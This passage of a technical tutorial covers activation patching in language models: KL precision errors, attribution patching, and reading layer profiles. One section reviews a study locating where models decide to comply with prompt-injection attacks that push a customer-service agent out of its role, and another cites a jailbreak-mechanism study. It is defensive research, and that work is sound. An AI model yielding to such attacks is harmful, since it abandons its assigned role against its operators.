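The threshold for dropping pairs depends on the measure. Niu and colleagues looked for pairs in which the gap between clean and corrupted scores was below 10⁻⁶ and found none. *Encoded Early, Used Late* scores its patches with a probe's confidence instead of the model's output, and it excludes results where the two baselines differ by less than 0.05, which removes 20.1% of them. For KL, a threshold of 0.01 roughly corresponds to moving 7 percentage points of probability from one of two equally likely tokens to the other. The rule should use only the baseline,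 so that the patched results don't influence which pairs remain. The same pairs should be used at every layer. A paper should also report how many pairs it dropped, because the profile covers only the pairs that remain.

A researcher can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing pairs at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputing the whole profile, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values at each layer gives an interval. Each draw should include a pair's results for all layers, since results at neighbouring layers are correlated and the increments depend on both. The same resamples show how stable a peak is. If layer 3 has the largest increment in only 60% of them, the data don't clearly favour it over its neighbours.

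The resampled units also need to be independent. *Encoded Early, Used Late* resamples its 48 pairs, which include both directions of each swap and come from only 28 conversations. Its intervals may therefore be too narrow, and resampling conversations would be more cautious.

### Numerical precision

Small KL values can be wrong because of rounding. The formula adds positive and negative terms, which almost cancel when the two distributions are nearly the same. The terms may then be much larger than their sum, so the result may be mostly rounding error.

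*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. One experiment scored each connection in GPT-2 models by the KL divergence caused by removing it. Even with 32-bit numbers, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or wrong by more than 10%, depending on the model and task. The errors were in scores below about 10⁻⁶, so the 1,000 highest-scoring connections stayed the same. With 16-bit numbers, only 38% of the top 1,000 were correct in GPT-2 medium.

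The standard 16-bit calculation can also change how layers rank. Yang and colleagues compressed the weights of one layer at a time in a 28-layer Qwen model and ranked the layers by the resulting KL, which ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The 16-bit calculation gave a negative average KL for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order.

The remedy is to convert the saved logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, because converting the probabilities afterwards does not restore the lost precision. When Yang and colleagues fixed the KL function but kept 16-bit probabilities as its input, at least 96% of the KL values for two lightly compressed models were still off by 1% or more.

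No formula can recover precision the model lost before producing the logits. Yang and colleagues ran the same model with and without cached states from earlier tokens, two methods that are mathematically equivalent. The true KL between the outputs was about 10⁻¹⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and 10⁻³ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. A patching effect of 0.001 in a bfloat16 model could therefore be noise, particularly if the clean and patched runs use different code.

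The default "mean" option of PyTorch's `kl_div` function averages over the vocabulary as well as over prompts. KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, so this option makes it too small by a factor of the vocabulary's size. Recovery isn't affected if every run has the same scaling, unless the values become so small that they round to zero. Yang and colleagues found that this happened with 16-bit numbers, and the function returned a KL of 0 for all 28 layers.

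### Which output position to score

The two prompts must lead to different predictions at the output position. If a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the city of Paris", its next token is "the" for both landmarks, and the clean and corrupted distributions may be almost identical. Extending the prompt to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", or scoring a later position, solves this.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* found almost no KL effect at the position it used. In the study, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct plays both people in research-planning conversations. Each character has one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never states it. The study takes conversations that differ in one participant's expertise, computes the difference in the other participant's activations, and adds it to the residual stream just before the other participant's next message.

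Patching layer 8 shifted the output of a probe on the last layer by about 1% of the full difference. Patching layer 36 shifted it by 86%, and patching layer 40 or later shifted it by over 90%. Late patches also changed about a third of the five most likely tokens, but the KL was only about 10⁻⁸.

The preceding section's explanation, that the model was almost certain of its next token, requires an extremely peaked distribution. Suppose the top token has probability 1 − ε in both runs. The total KL is then ε times the KL among the remaining tokens. If the patch produces a KL of 0.1 among those tokens, a total of 10⁻⁸ requires ε = 10⁻⁷. The model would have to assign a probability of 99.99999% to the first token of a conversational message, which seems unlikely across 48 pairs.

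The scaling error described above could also explain the result. Llama 3.3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so averaging over the vocabulary would turn a true KL of 0.0013 into 10⁻⁸. Rounding could have affected the reported values, since 32-bit calculations are unreliable for values this small, but it wouldn't hide a true KL as large as 0.0013. The patches also substantially changed the direction of the final-layer activations, with a cosine dissimilarity of about 0.40, so a nearly unchanged output would be somewhat surprising.

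The researcher could settle the question by checking the top token's probability in the unpatched run and summing the KL over the vocabulary in 64-bit arithmetic. If the top probability is close to 1, the researcher should score a later position. Otherwise, the calculation is probably wrong.

The researcher can choose a good position before patching anything by adding the same continuation to both prompts and computing KL(clean ‖ corrupted) at each token. Positions where this baseline is close to zero can't show a recovery. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) scores only the first output token, though it says the ideal measure would compare entire responses. The first token is a reasonable choice for jailbreaks because refusals and compliant replies often begin with different words.

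### Answers of several tokens

To score an answer of several tokens, a researcher can add the same answer to the prompt in the clean, corrupted and patched runs and read the distribution at each of its tokens. This is called teacher forcing. If p_t and q_t are the clean and patched distributions at token t, given the same earlier answer tokens, the total is

KL_total = Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t)

If the answers are random samples from the clean run, the average of this sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole answers. A single answer, such as the most likely one, gives only the divergence along that answer.

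*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) averages the KL over the token positions relevant to the output instead of summing it. This doesn't change the recovery within a pair, because the number of positions cancels. The researcher should still combine the positions before dividing by the baseline. Once a model has produced the first part of "Reykjavik", the rest may be almost certain in every run, so computing recovery separately for those tokens would mean dividing one tiny number by another.

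A last-token profile is guaranteed to end at 1 only for the first answer token. For a longer answer, the total recovery need not end at 1 and may fall in the last few layers.

When researchers compare two answers of different lengths, the scoring method can change which answer ranks higher. Niu and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) divides that sum by the number of tokens. For example, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2 has a log-probability of −1.61. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 has a sum of −2.30 and an average of −1.15, so it ranks below the one-token answer by sum but above it by average. If both answers have the same number of tokens, the two methods give the same recovery.

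### What a profile costs

A profile at one site in GPT-2 XL takes 50 forward passes per prompt pair, or 25,000 passes for 500 pairs. The layers before the patch compute the same values as in the corrupted run, so starting each patched run from the patched layer saves about half of the work. If the patch covers only the last token, the earlier tokens' states don't change, so each patched run can reuse their cached states and process only the last token, provided that every run uses the cache in the same way.

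The number of forward passes grows quickly for smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs. An exact search would need a forward pass for each one.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the measure M as a linear function of each activation a near the corrupted run:

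effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, attribution patching was a poor approximation for the residual stream, which a layer profile patches, and for the first MLP. It was a good approximation for attention heads and most other sublayer outputs. Replacing a whole residual stream is a large change, and a linear approximation works best for small changes. Kramár and colleagues also suggest ordinary patching for whole layers. A layer profile needs relatively few runs, so it makes sense to compute it exactly and save attribution patching for heads and neurons.

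The estimates can be poor for small components too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared estimated and exact effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the exact effects.

### Why the shortcut fails with KL

The zero scores that KL gives in attribution patching arise when the gradient comes from the clean run, as it does when researchers estimate noising. Let p be the clean distribution and q the distribution of the current run, with logits z. The slope of KL with respect to the logit of token t is

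∂KL(p ‖ q)/∂z_t = q(t) − p(t)

In the clean run q equals p, so the slope is zero for every token. Activations affect the output only through the logits, so their gradients are also zero.

What remains is the squared term from the preceding section. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives it for a small change Δz in the clean logits:

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Δz

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. A linear estimate can't capture this term.

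The four-token example shows how well the possible remedies work. Suppose a patch acts directly on the logits and switches them between their clean and corrupted values. KL(clean ‖ patched) changes by 1.03, and the methods estimate the size of this change as follows:

| Method | Estimated change in KL |
|---|---|
| Slope at the clean run | 0 |
| Slope at the corrupted run | 1.83 |
| Average slope at five evenly spaced points, the last at the clean run | 0.85 |
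| Average slope at the midpoints of five equal steps | 1.03 |
| Second-order formula at the clean run | 0.97 |
| Exact patch | 1.03 |

Nanda's version takes the gradient of KL at the corrupted run, where it is nonzero. The jailbreak study likewise measures KL from the original prompt's output and takes its gradient at the jailbreak run. In the example, however, this gives a recovery of 1.77, which is impossible because KL can't be negative. KL's slope is steep at the corrupted run and flattens towards the clean run, so a linear estimate overshoots.

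Averaging gradients taken at several points between the two runs reduces this error. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* does this with blended inputs in five steps, which in theory makes the method five times as slow as ordinary attribution patching. The number of steps can affect a study's conclusion. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the main measurement, a difference in attribution similarity, was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with three, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. A simple check is to increase the number of steps until the result stops changing.

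According to *Beyond Patching*, KL-based attribution has the advantage of optimising the same quantity researchers later use to judge the circuit. But this also means the evaluation can't reveal a weakness in KL itself.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the second-order term to the linear estimate. They designed it to correct unreliable estimates for individual components, but for KL at the clean run it would be the entire estimate. For a large patch, they split the change into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction needs one forward pass and two backward passes per component, so it takes more compute than an exact patch of a single layer.

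Another approach is to patch some components exactly and use the results to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured a sample of neurons exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error. With logit difference as the measure, this reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. The method wouldn't fix KL estimates from the clean run, because those are all zero and adding the same number to each doesn't show which components matter.

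For heads and neurons, the simplest remedy is to compute the attribution scores with logit difference, or with KL at several points between the two runs. Kramár and colleagues then patch the highest-scoring components exactly, which removes false positives. This check misses components whose scores are wrongly estimated to be near zero, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to test whether the search has missed any with large effects.

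## Reading the profile

In a residual-stream profile, the layers where the curve changes are more informative than its highest point. Papers often report the highest point as the layer where a behaviour is located, but it is usually a poor guide. What a change in a profile means depends on whether the patch replaced the whole residual stream at a position or only the output of one sublayer.

### Level and increment

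In a residual-stream profile, the level at layer ℓ is the recovery R_ℓ. It shows how much of the difference between the prompts a position carries in a form that later layers can use. The increment shows how much one more layer changes the recovery. In a sublayer profile, each level already concerns a single layer, so the increments have no special meaning.

In a last-token profile with a single donor prompt, each increment measures the effect of letting one layer read clean earlier tokens instead of corrupted ones. For example, R_20 − R_19 measures this effect for layer 20. If we patch the last token after layer 19, layer 20 starts from a clean vector at that token, but its attention sublayer also reads the earlier tokens, which are still corrupted. If we patch after layer 20 instead, we insert the vector that layer 20 produces when the earlier tokens are clean too. The two patched runs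 don't differ in any other way.

If layer 20's attention brings in nothing that differs between the prompts, the increment is exactly zero, whatever the MLP does. An MLP could turn "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris" at the last token without changing the profile. A rise in a last-token profile therefore shows that information has arrived from other tokens. The profile can't show whether the layer also transforms that information.

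The table gives the usual reading of each shape under denoising.

| Shape | Residual stream at one position | Output of one sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero, then a step | Information from other tokens reaches this position around the step | Only sublayers after the step have an effect when patched alone |
| Gradual rise | Information arrives over many layers, or at different layers in different prompts | Later sublayers have larger effects |
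| Isolated peak | The position holds the signal until other tokens have read it | The prediction depends on what this sublayer adds |
| Flat and high | The position carries the signal throughout | Any one sublayer is enough, which is unusual and may be a mistake |
| Flat and low | The signal takes another route | No sublayer is enough alone, though many may contribute together |
| Below zero | The patch moves the output away from the clean run | The sublayer works against the clean answer |
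| Above one | The patch leaves out something that normally weakens the answer | Other components normally offset part of this sublayer's effect |

### Steps and falls

A position can have a recovery near zero even if it already holds useful information. In *Deneb-Vritra*, patching the marker tokens restored less than 0.05 of the effect before layer 13 and more than half of it at layer 16. The study attributes the low early recovery to the markers reading the corrupted names again in layers 13 to 16, which undoes any earlier patch.

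Patching an earlier token, where the two prompts contain different words, gives the opposite profile, which starts high and falls once attention has copied the word's information to later tokens. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, found this pattern in three Llama models. One of their prompts lists two fields with their values and asks for the value of one field. Patching the word that names the requested field often changed the answer in early layers but rarely after a certain layer. Patching the last token had almost no effect until about that layer and a larger effect afterwards.

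Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the boundary as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and begins to carry it out. The fall shows only that the rest of the model no longer depends on that word's vector. The model could have begun carrying out the instruction at other tokens before the boundary, or could begin after it. In two-step versions of the tasks, the boundary was at about the same layer. This fits the narrower interpretation, because the model has to read the same word however many steps follow.

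The more steeply the profile falls, the fewer layers the reading takes. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, shifts its answer to another question about chess. The two conversations being compared differ only in the answer token, "Yes" or "No", so patching that token's embedding reproduces the whole shift and the profile starts at 1. In Qwen models, the profile stayed near 1 until 35–65% of the way through the layers and then fell steeply. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall at 15–30% and declined gradually. A statement like "the model reads the answer at layer 14" could therefore make sense for the Qwen models but not for the others.

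If a step at layer 16 means that all the necessary information has reached the last token, the model shouldn't need attention after that layer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) tested this on three-digit addition by setting the output of every attention sublayer to zero from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy collapsed when the zeroing started at layer 16 or earlier, and hardly changed when it started at layer 17 or later. The MLPs after layer 16 were still working, so they may do part of the addition even though the last-token profile has levelled off.

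### Gradual rises and late maxima

A profile can rise gradually because different pieces of information arrive at different layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama adds a number of days to a weekday. The number of days reached the last token at about layer 15, and the starting day seemed to reach it at layer 18.

Averaging can also produce a gradual rise that no single prompt shows. If ten prompts each jump from 0 to 1 at a different layer from 11 to 20, their average climbs by 0.1 per layer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched between requests for a tool and small talk. In a Gemma model, the effect peaked at layers 15 and 16 for two of the five requests and at layer 33 for the other three. The average peak position would be layer 26, where none of them peaked. Plotting a thin line for each prompt pair behind the mean is enough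 to show such differences.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) swapped states between sentences that use a word such as "bank" in two different senses. They then measured what fraction of the ten most likely next tokens matched the donor's. This overlap rose gradually across the layers in three models. For homonyms in GPT-2 small, it was 0.34 in early layers, 0.77–0.79 in middle layers and 0.96–0.97 in late layers.

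Their other score also shows that most of the change had happened by the middle layers, although its values rise much more steeply. It divides the KL divergence of the patched output from the original one by its divergence from the donor's. The median went from about 0.1 in early layers to 22–25 in middle layers and 820–1,033 in late ones. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so if a patch moves the output a fraction f of the way to the donor's, the ratio is about (f/(1 − f))². Ratios of 0.12, 23 and 1,000 then correspond to about 0.26, 0.83 and 0.97 of the way, close to the token overlaps.

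Scott and colleagues conclude that late-layer states determine the output, even though the two senses look more alike there by cosine similarity. The patching supports this, but it doesn't show that the late layers distinguish the senses. At the position where the model makes its prediction, a patch in the last layers determines the output regardless of what those layers compute, so finding the largest effect in late layers is weak evidence that the computation happens there. The tool-calling study avoids the mistake of treating the layer with the largest effect as the location of a mechanism.

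Sublayer profiles have a milder form of this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component in layer N has already received clean inputs from every layer before it. A high value for the MLP in layer 25 can therefore include the effect of an attention head in layer 10 whose output the MLP only passed on.

### Isolated peaks

An isolated peak in a residual-stream profile often marks a token that holds information for a few layers. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a vision-language model sees a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?". To answer, the model has to find the right panel and then read its letter. Patching the word "star" at layers 16 to 20 transferred the choice of panel, but only weakly. From layer 23, patching the colon where the model gives its answer transferred the choice.

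The study then patched individual attention heads at the shape word. Replacing the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 transferred the choice in 85.9% of cases, while replacing those of 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. Together, a brief residual-stream peak and a strong sublayer effect in the same layers are good evidence that those layers compute the behaviour, and stronger evidence than either result alone.

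If a last-token profile uses a single donor and compares next-token distributions, it has to end at 1, so it can't have an isolated peak. If a last-token profile does fall after rising, the donor is probably an average, the measure covers more than the next token, or the patch has produced an answer that matches neither run.

### Flat profiles

Van Koevering and Field (2026) give an example of a high, almost flat profile in *It's How You Ask*. They rewrote requests for emails and job applications in two styles, one with more features common in women's writing, such as hedges and tag questions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they replaced activations from one version with those from the other and measured the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. The divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22.

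Van Koevering and Field conclude that layers 0 to 7 make the strongest causal contribution. But an early patch at tokens where the wording differs is close to rewriting the prompt, so it should have a large effect even if those layers do nothing special with the style. The curve also falls by only about 17% by layer 22. Interpreting its height requires the KL divergence between the two unpatched outputs. If that is also around 6.5, an early patch may have swapped one response for the other, but if it is much smaller, the patch has mostly damaged the output.

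They also cite a probe that identified the style best at layer 5, with 98.8% accuracy. The probe was already 96.2% accurate at layer 1 and stayed above 96% through the final layer, so its peak adds little evidence that the style is computed in early layers.

A sublayer profile can be flat and low even when the sublayers matter. Twenty sublayers might each contribute a little, or each might matter only in combination with another. A flat, low residual-stream profile at one token is more informative, because it shows that patching that token's vector is not enough by itself at any layer. The next step is to patch other tokens, or several together.

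### Below zero and above one

In the four-token example, the patch that made the model answer "London" had a negative delta-KL. A negative value doesn't show whether a patch damaged the model or led it to another sensible answer.

Components that make the right answer less likely, like the two harmful heads in GPT-2 small, can cause values above one as well as below zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a set with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to explain 100% or more of a behaviour.

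A residual-stream profile can exceed one for a similar reason. In Armstrong's experiment, patching the answer token in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Base reproduced up to 1.35 times the full shift in log-odds. With such a patch, later tokens read "No" in the early layers and "Yes" afterwards. If the effects of the early and later layers are roughly additive, reading "Yes" instead of "No" in the early layers must contribute about −0.35 times the full shift, pushing the second answer in the opposite direction. The overall shift hides this opposing effect. KL recovery can't exceed one, so a KL profile would have shown it as an imperfect match.

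### Onset, width and centre of mass

On a long plateau, small differences between prompts can decide which layer is highest. Three other summaries use more of the curve:

- The onset is the first layer where the profile reaches a chosen fraction of its peak, such as 75%.
- The width is the number of consecutive layers that stay above that threshold.
- The centre of mass is a weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ ℓ·w_ℓ / Σ w_ℓ, where the weights w_ℓ are the levels or the increments.

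The six-layer example from the preceding section gives these values:

| Summary | KL | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Onset at 50% of the peak | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Onset at 75% of the peak | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Width at 75% of the peak | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Centre of mass of the levels above 75% | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Centre of mass of the increments | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

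The peak layer is the same for every measure because the profile has to end at 1. The plateau also pulls the centre of mass of the levels towards the end. For a last-token profile, the centre of mass of the increments is the better summary because it shows where the profile rises. If the profile falls anywhere, some increments are negative, and plotting them is safer than averaging them.

The onset depends on the threshold. In *Deneb-Vritra*, recovery passed 0.5 at layer 16 on two sets of prompts, but passed 0.9 at layer 16 on one set and layer 19 on the other. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list the first layer that crosses a threshold separately for each measure and each patching direction, so readers can see how much the onset varies.

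Pola and Balasubramanian fit a step to the profile instead of using a threshold. They try every place to split the layers into two groups and choose the split that puts the values closest to their group's mean. This works well for a sharp change, but it always finds a boundary, even when the values change at a constant rate across the layers, in which case the boundary falls in the middle. They also report the mean on each side, which helps readers judge the size of the step.

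Another option is to patch in both directions. *From Representation to Readout* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, patched between two versions of a model and subtracted the reverse patching ratio from the forward one. A positive difference at a layer indicates that the effect is already present there, and a negative difference indicates that it emerges later. The difference was clearly negative at layer 8 on two sets of mathematics problems. The study places the onset between layers 8 and 20 on one set and after layer 8 on the other. These locations are imprecise, but they match the evidence.

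### A leverage point in prompt injection

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* is a good paper for practising these readings. It gave five models the role of a customer-service agent and sent them 300 queries, many of which tried to make the model abandon the role. The researchers took the average state from runs where the model resisted and patched it into runs where the model complied, at the last prompt token. They then let the model continue and counted how often it now resisted. This flip rate measures behaviour rather than KL, so it can miss a patch that moves the model most of the way towards resisting without changing its response.

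The most detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. At every layer, a probe could detect with at least 80% accuracy whether a prompt contained an attack. Patching had little effect through layer 18. The flip rate then rose sharply, reached about 90% at layer 24 and stayed high through the last layer.

Part of this gap arises because the probe tests whether the attack can be detected from a layer's activations, while the patch tests whether replacing those activations changes the model's behaviour. A model can detect an attack and still resist it, so accurate detection at layer 1 isn't evidence that compliance is determined that early. The low flip rates also don't show that the first 18 layers are irrelevant, because later layers can retrieve information about the attack again from earlier tokens.

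To find out whether layer 24 produces the effect, the researchers patched the attention and MLP outputs separately at seven layers. These are the flip rates at five of them:

| Layer | Whole residual stream | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

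They conclude that layer 24 is a leverage point, not a computation site. The signal is already in the residual stream when it reaches the layer, and the patch intercepts it as it passes through. This claim is more careful than the paper's title suggests, and it is probably right. But a case flips only when the effect passes a threshold, so two sublayers that each flip 21% of cases might flip many more together. The increases in flip rate between layers are better evidence. In a version of the experiment where the attack followed a harmless first message, the flip rate was 11% at layer 16, 66% at layer 20 and 87% at layer 24, so most of the rise came before layer 24. None of the seven layers lies between 16 and 24, where the computation or the transfer from other tokens is most likely to happen.

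The study's controls clarify the plateau. On prompts where the model complied in some runs and resisted in others, patching in the average resisting state at layer 24 raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93. The average complying state left it almost unchanged, at 0.54, and a random change of the same size lowered it to 0.15. At layers 28 to 32, however, even the average complying state began to cause resistance, so a high flip rate there is less specific to the resisting state.

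The same thing happened on BIPIA, a public benchmark, where 23 attacks had succeeded:

| Layer | Flip rate | Flip rate with a random change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

The raw profile looks like a step followed by a plateau, but subtracting the control turns it into a peak. The subtraction also moves the centre of mass, calculated over layers 24 onwards, from layer 29.8 to layer 26.8.

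The researchers regard the window of high flip rates as more reliable than the peak layer. The window's onset is the first layer where the flip rate reaches 75% of its peak, and its centre of mass weights each layer by its flip rate. In Qwen3-4B, the main experiment and the two-message version both peak at layer 24, but their centres of mass are 31.4 and 26.1. Most of this difference arises because the flip rate stays high to the last layer in the main experiment but falls to 48% in the two-message version. The onset can also shift with a single case. It is layer 20 in the two-message version, where 41 of 62 cases flipped, but would have been layer 24 if 40 had flipped. The window's width counts only sampled layers, so it isn't comparable between sweeps with different spacing.

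On more varied prompts from two other public collections, the peak fell to 12.2%, again at layer 24. The researchers conclude that the location is stable even when the effect is weak. However, 12.2% of the 90 cases is 11 flips, compared with 9 at layer 26 and at every later layer tested, and a difference of two flips is too small to single out layer 24. There is stronger evidence for a rise after layer 18, since no layer up to 18 had more than 3 flips and every layer tested from 20 onwards had at least 8. A random change at layer 24 flipped only one case.

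The researchers also tested their result by training a classifier at three layers to separate attacks from harmless queries with similar vocabulary. The chance that the classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless query was 0.888 at layer 1, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. The researchers describe this as validation of the causal account. The scores show that layer 24 contains a cleaner signal than the first or last layer. But testing only three layers can't show that 24 is the best of 36, and a classifier is another kind of probe, so it doesn't help to establish where the model computes the decision.

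The effect was much weaker in other kinds of model. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the flip rate peaked at 21%, at layer 31. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random change. Both models could still have a mechanism for complying despite these flat, low profiles. A model that reasons first may decide whether to comply over many generated tokens, which a patch at the last prompt token affects only indirectly.

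### Splitting the results by outcome

An average profile can combine cases that behave in opposite ways. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patching from the baseline run raised a forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed the instruction not to use the word. On prompts where it had disobeyed, the same patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, at layer 24. The instruction had therefore suppressed the word in the typical success but made it more likely in the typical failure among the patched prompts.

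Pooling the 125 successes and 125 failures would give an average change of roughly 0.12 at the last layer and a slightly negative one around layer 24, but neither average would be representative of the successes or the failures.

An unsigned divergence would also hide the reversal. Suppose a patch raises a word's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 in one case and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5 in another, with a single alternative taking the remaining probability. The average change is zero, so the patch appears to have no effect. The KL divergence between the unpatched and patched outputs detects a change, but it is 0.08 in both cases and doesn't show that the probabilities moved in opposite directions. Delta-KL doesn't show this either, because both patches bring the output closer to the run without the instruction and so count as positive. Researchers also need a signed measure and a separate curve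 for each outcome.

Part of the contrast comes from how the study defines the groups. A failure is a prompt where the model's most likely answer contains the forbidden word, so the word's probability under the instruction is already high. The patch at the last layer reproduces the baseline prediction, so the values there only measure how much the instruction changed the output. The values at earlier layers show that in failures this change is close to its full size by layer 24, while in successes most of it appears only at layers 26 and 27. The instruction therefore seems to raise the word's probability earlier in the network than it lowers it.

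### When a patch produces a third answer

So far, most patched outputs have been somewhere between the clean and corrupted ones. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) found that a patch can instead produce a confident, sensible answer that is wrong for both prompts. They tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that require finding information in a text.

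Suppose the donor prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. The receiving prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. Variengien and Winsor patched the last token's state at each layer of Pythia-2.8B and found three ranges:

- Before layer 13, the model gave the receiving prompt's own answer, "Bob".
- At layers 15 and 16, it answered "Paris", applying the donor's question to the receiving story.
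- After layer 27, it mostly gave the donor's answer, "Valencia".

So at layer 16, the last token holds the question but not yet the answer, and later layers look up the answer in whatever story is present. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state must represent the question's meaning and not just its wording or position. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the third answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gave the correct answer.

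To check whether patching makes the model behave unnaturally, Variengien and Winsor wrote ordinary prompts that combined the receiving story with the donor's question. In Pythia-2.8B, the late components' attention patterns and direct effects on the output differed by less than 12% between these prompts and the patched runs. The patch therefore seems to trigger the model's usual way of finding the answer, though the check covers only one model and one task.

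An ordinary recovery profile can miss all of this. If the clean, corrupted and patched runs each put nearly all their probability on a different token, every pair of outputs is close to the maximum Jensen-Shannon distance. Recovery is then close to 0, as it would be for a patch that does nothing. With KL, recovery depends on the tiny probabilities the runs give to unlikely tokens, and it may be far below zero. In both cases the profile would seem to show that nothing useful happens until layer 27.

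Measuring the distance to both unpatched runs reveals the problem. An output far from both is either damaged or a third answer, and its most likely tokens usually show which. Planning for third answers when writing the prompts is better still. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* chooses its pairs of images and questions so that each kind of information a patch might carry leads to a different letter. Patching the colon left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases up to layer 20. From layer 23 to 29, the model gave whichever letter the receiving image had at the position of the donor's answer, and from layer 30 it gave the donor's own letter in at least 95% of cases. It almost never applied the donor's question to the receiving image. By layer 23, the colon therefore held a location in the image, whereas in Variengien and Winsor's experiments the last token held a question in the middle layers.

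## Controls and the ways a profile misleads

These readings of a profile assume that the patch wrote the intended activation in the intended place, and that the output changed because of what the activation contained. A coding mistake or a patch that only disturbs the model can produce an equally smooth curve. Six controls catch most of these problems. It is best to run them in this order, because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret.

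| Control | What to patch in | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | The run's own activations | No change |
| Full patch | The clean residual stream at every position | Recovery of 1 |
| Random vector | The corrupted activation plus a random vector as long as the clean-minus-corrupted difference | Recovery near or below 0 |
| Unrelated donor | An activation from a prompt on another subject | No specific shift towards the clean answer |
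| Same-label donor | An activation from another prompt with the receiving run's answer | The answer stays the same |
| Held-out prompts | The original patch, at layers chosen beforehand | About the same recovery as before |

### Faults in the code

In a self-patch, the researcher saves an activation and writes it back at the same place in a second run of the same prompt. If the code reads from layer 12 but writes to layer 11, the output changes, so this control reveals misaligned layers and positions. It can't reveal a patch that never takes effect, because that changes nothing either. The full patch detects this failure, because recovery stays at 0.

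The output of a self-patch matches exactly only if both runs do the same arithmetic in the same order. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with and without the usual cache of earlier tokens' states. Every pair of runs produced different text, even when the model always chose its most likely token. In 32-bit arithmetic, no tokens changed. If only one run uses a cache, a self-patch can therefore fail even when the patching code is correct.

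Chodavarapu and Xu also copied the residual stream from cache-free runs into cached ones. Copying it at every layer at once increased the divergence on average, and they concluded that the discrepancy lies in the cache. Patching every layer guarantees that the prediction for the next token matches the cache-free run, so the divergence could increase only if the score depends on the cache itself or on later tokens, which read cached states that the patch did not change.

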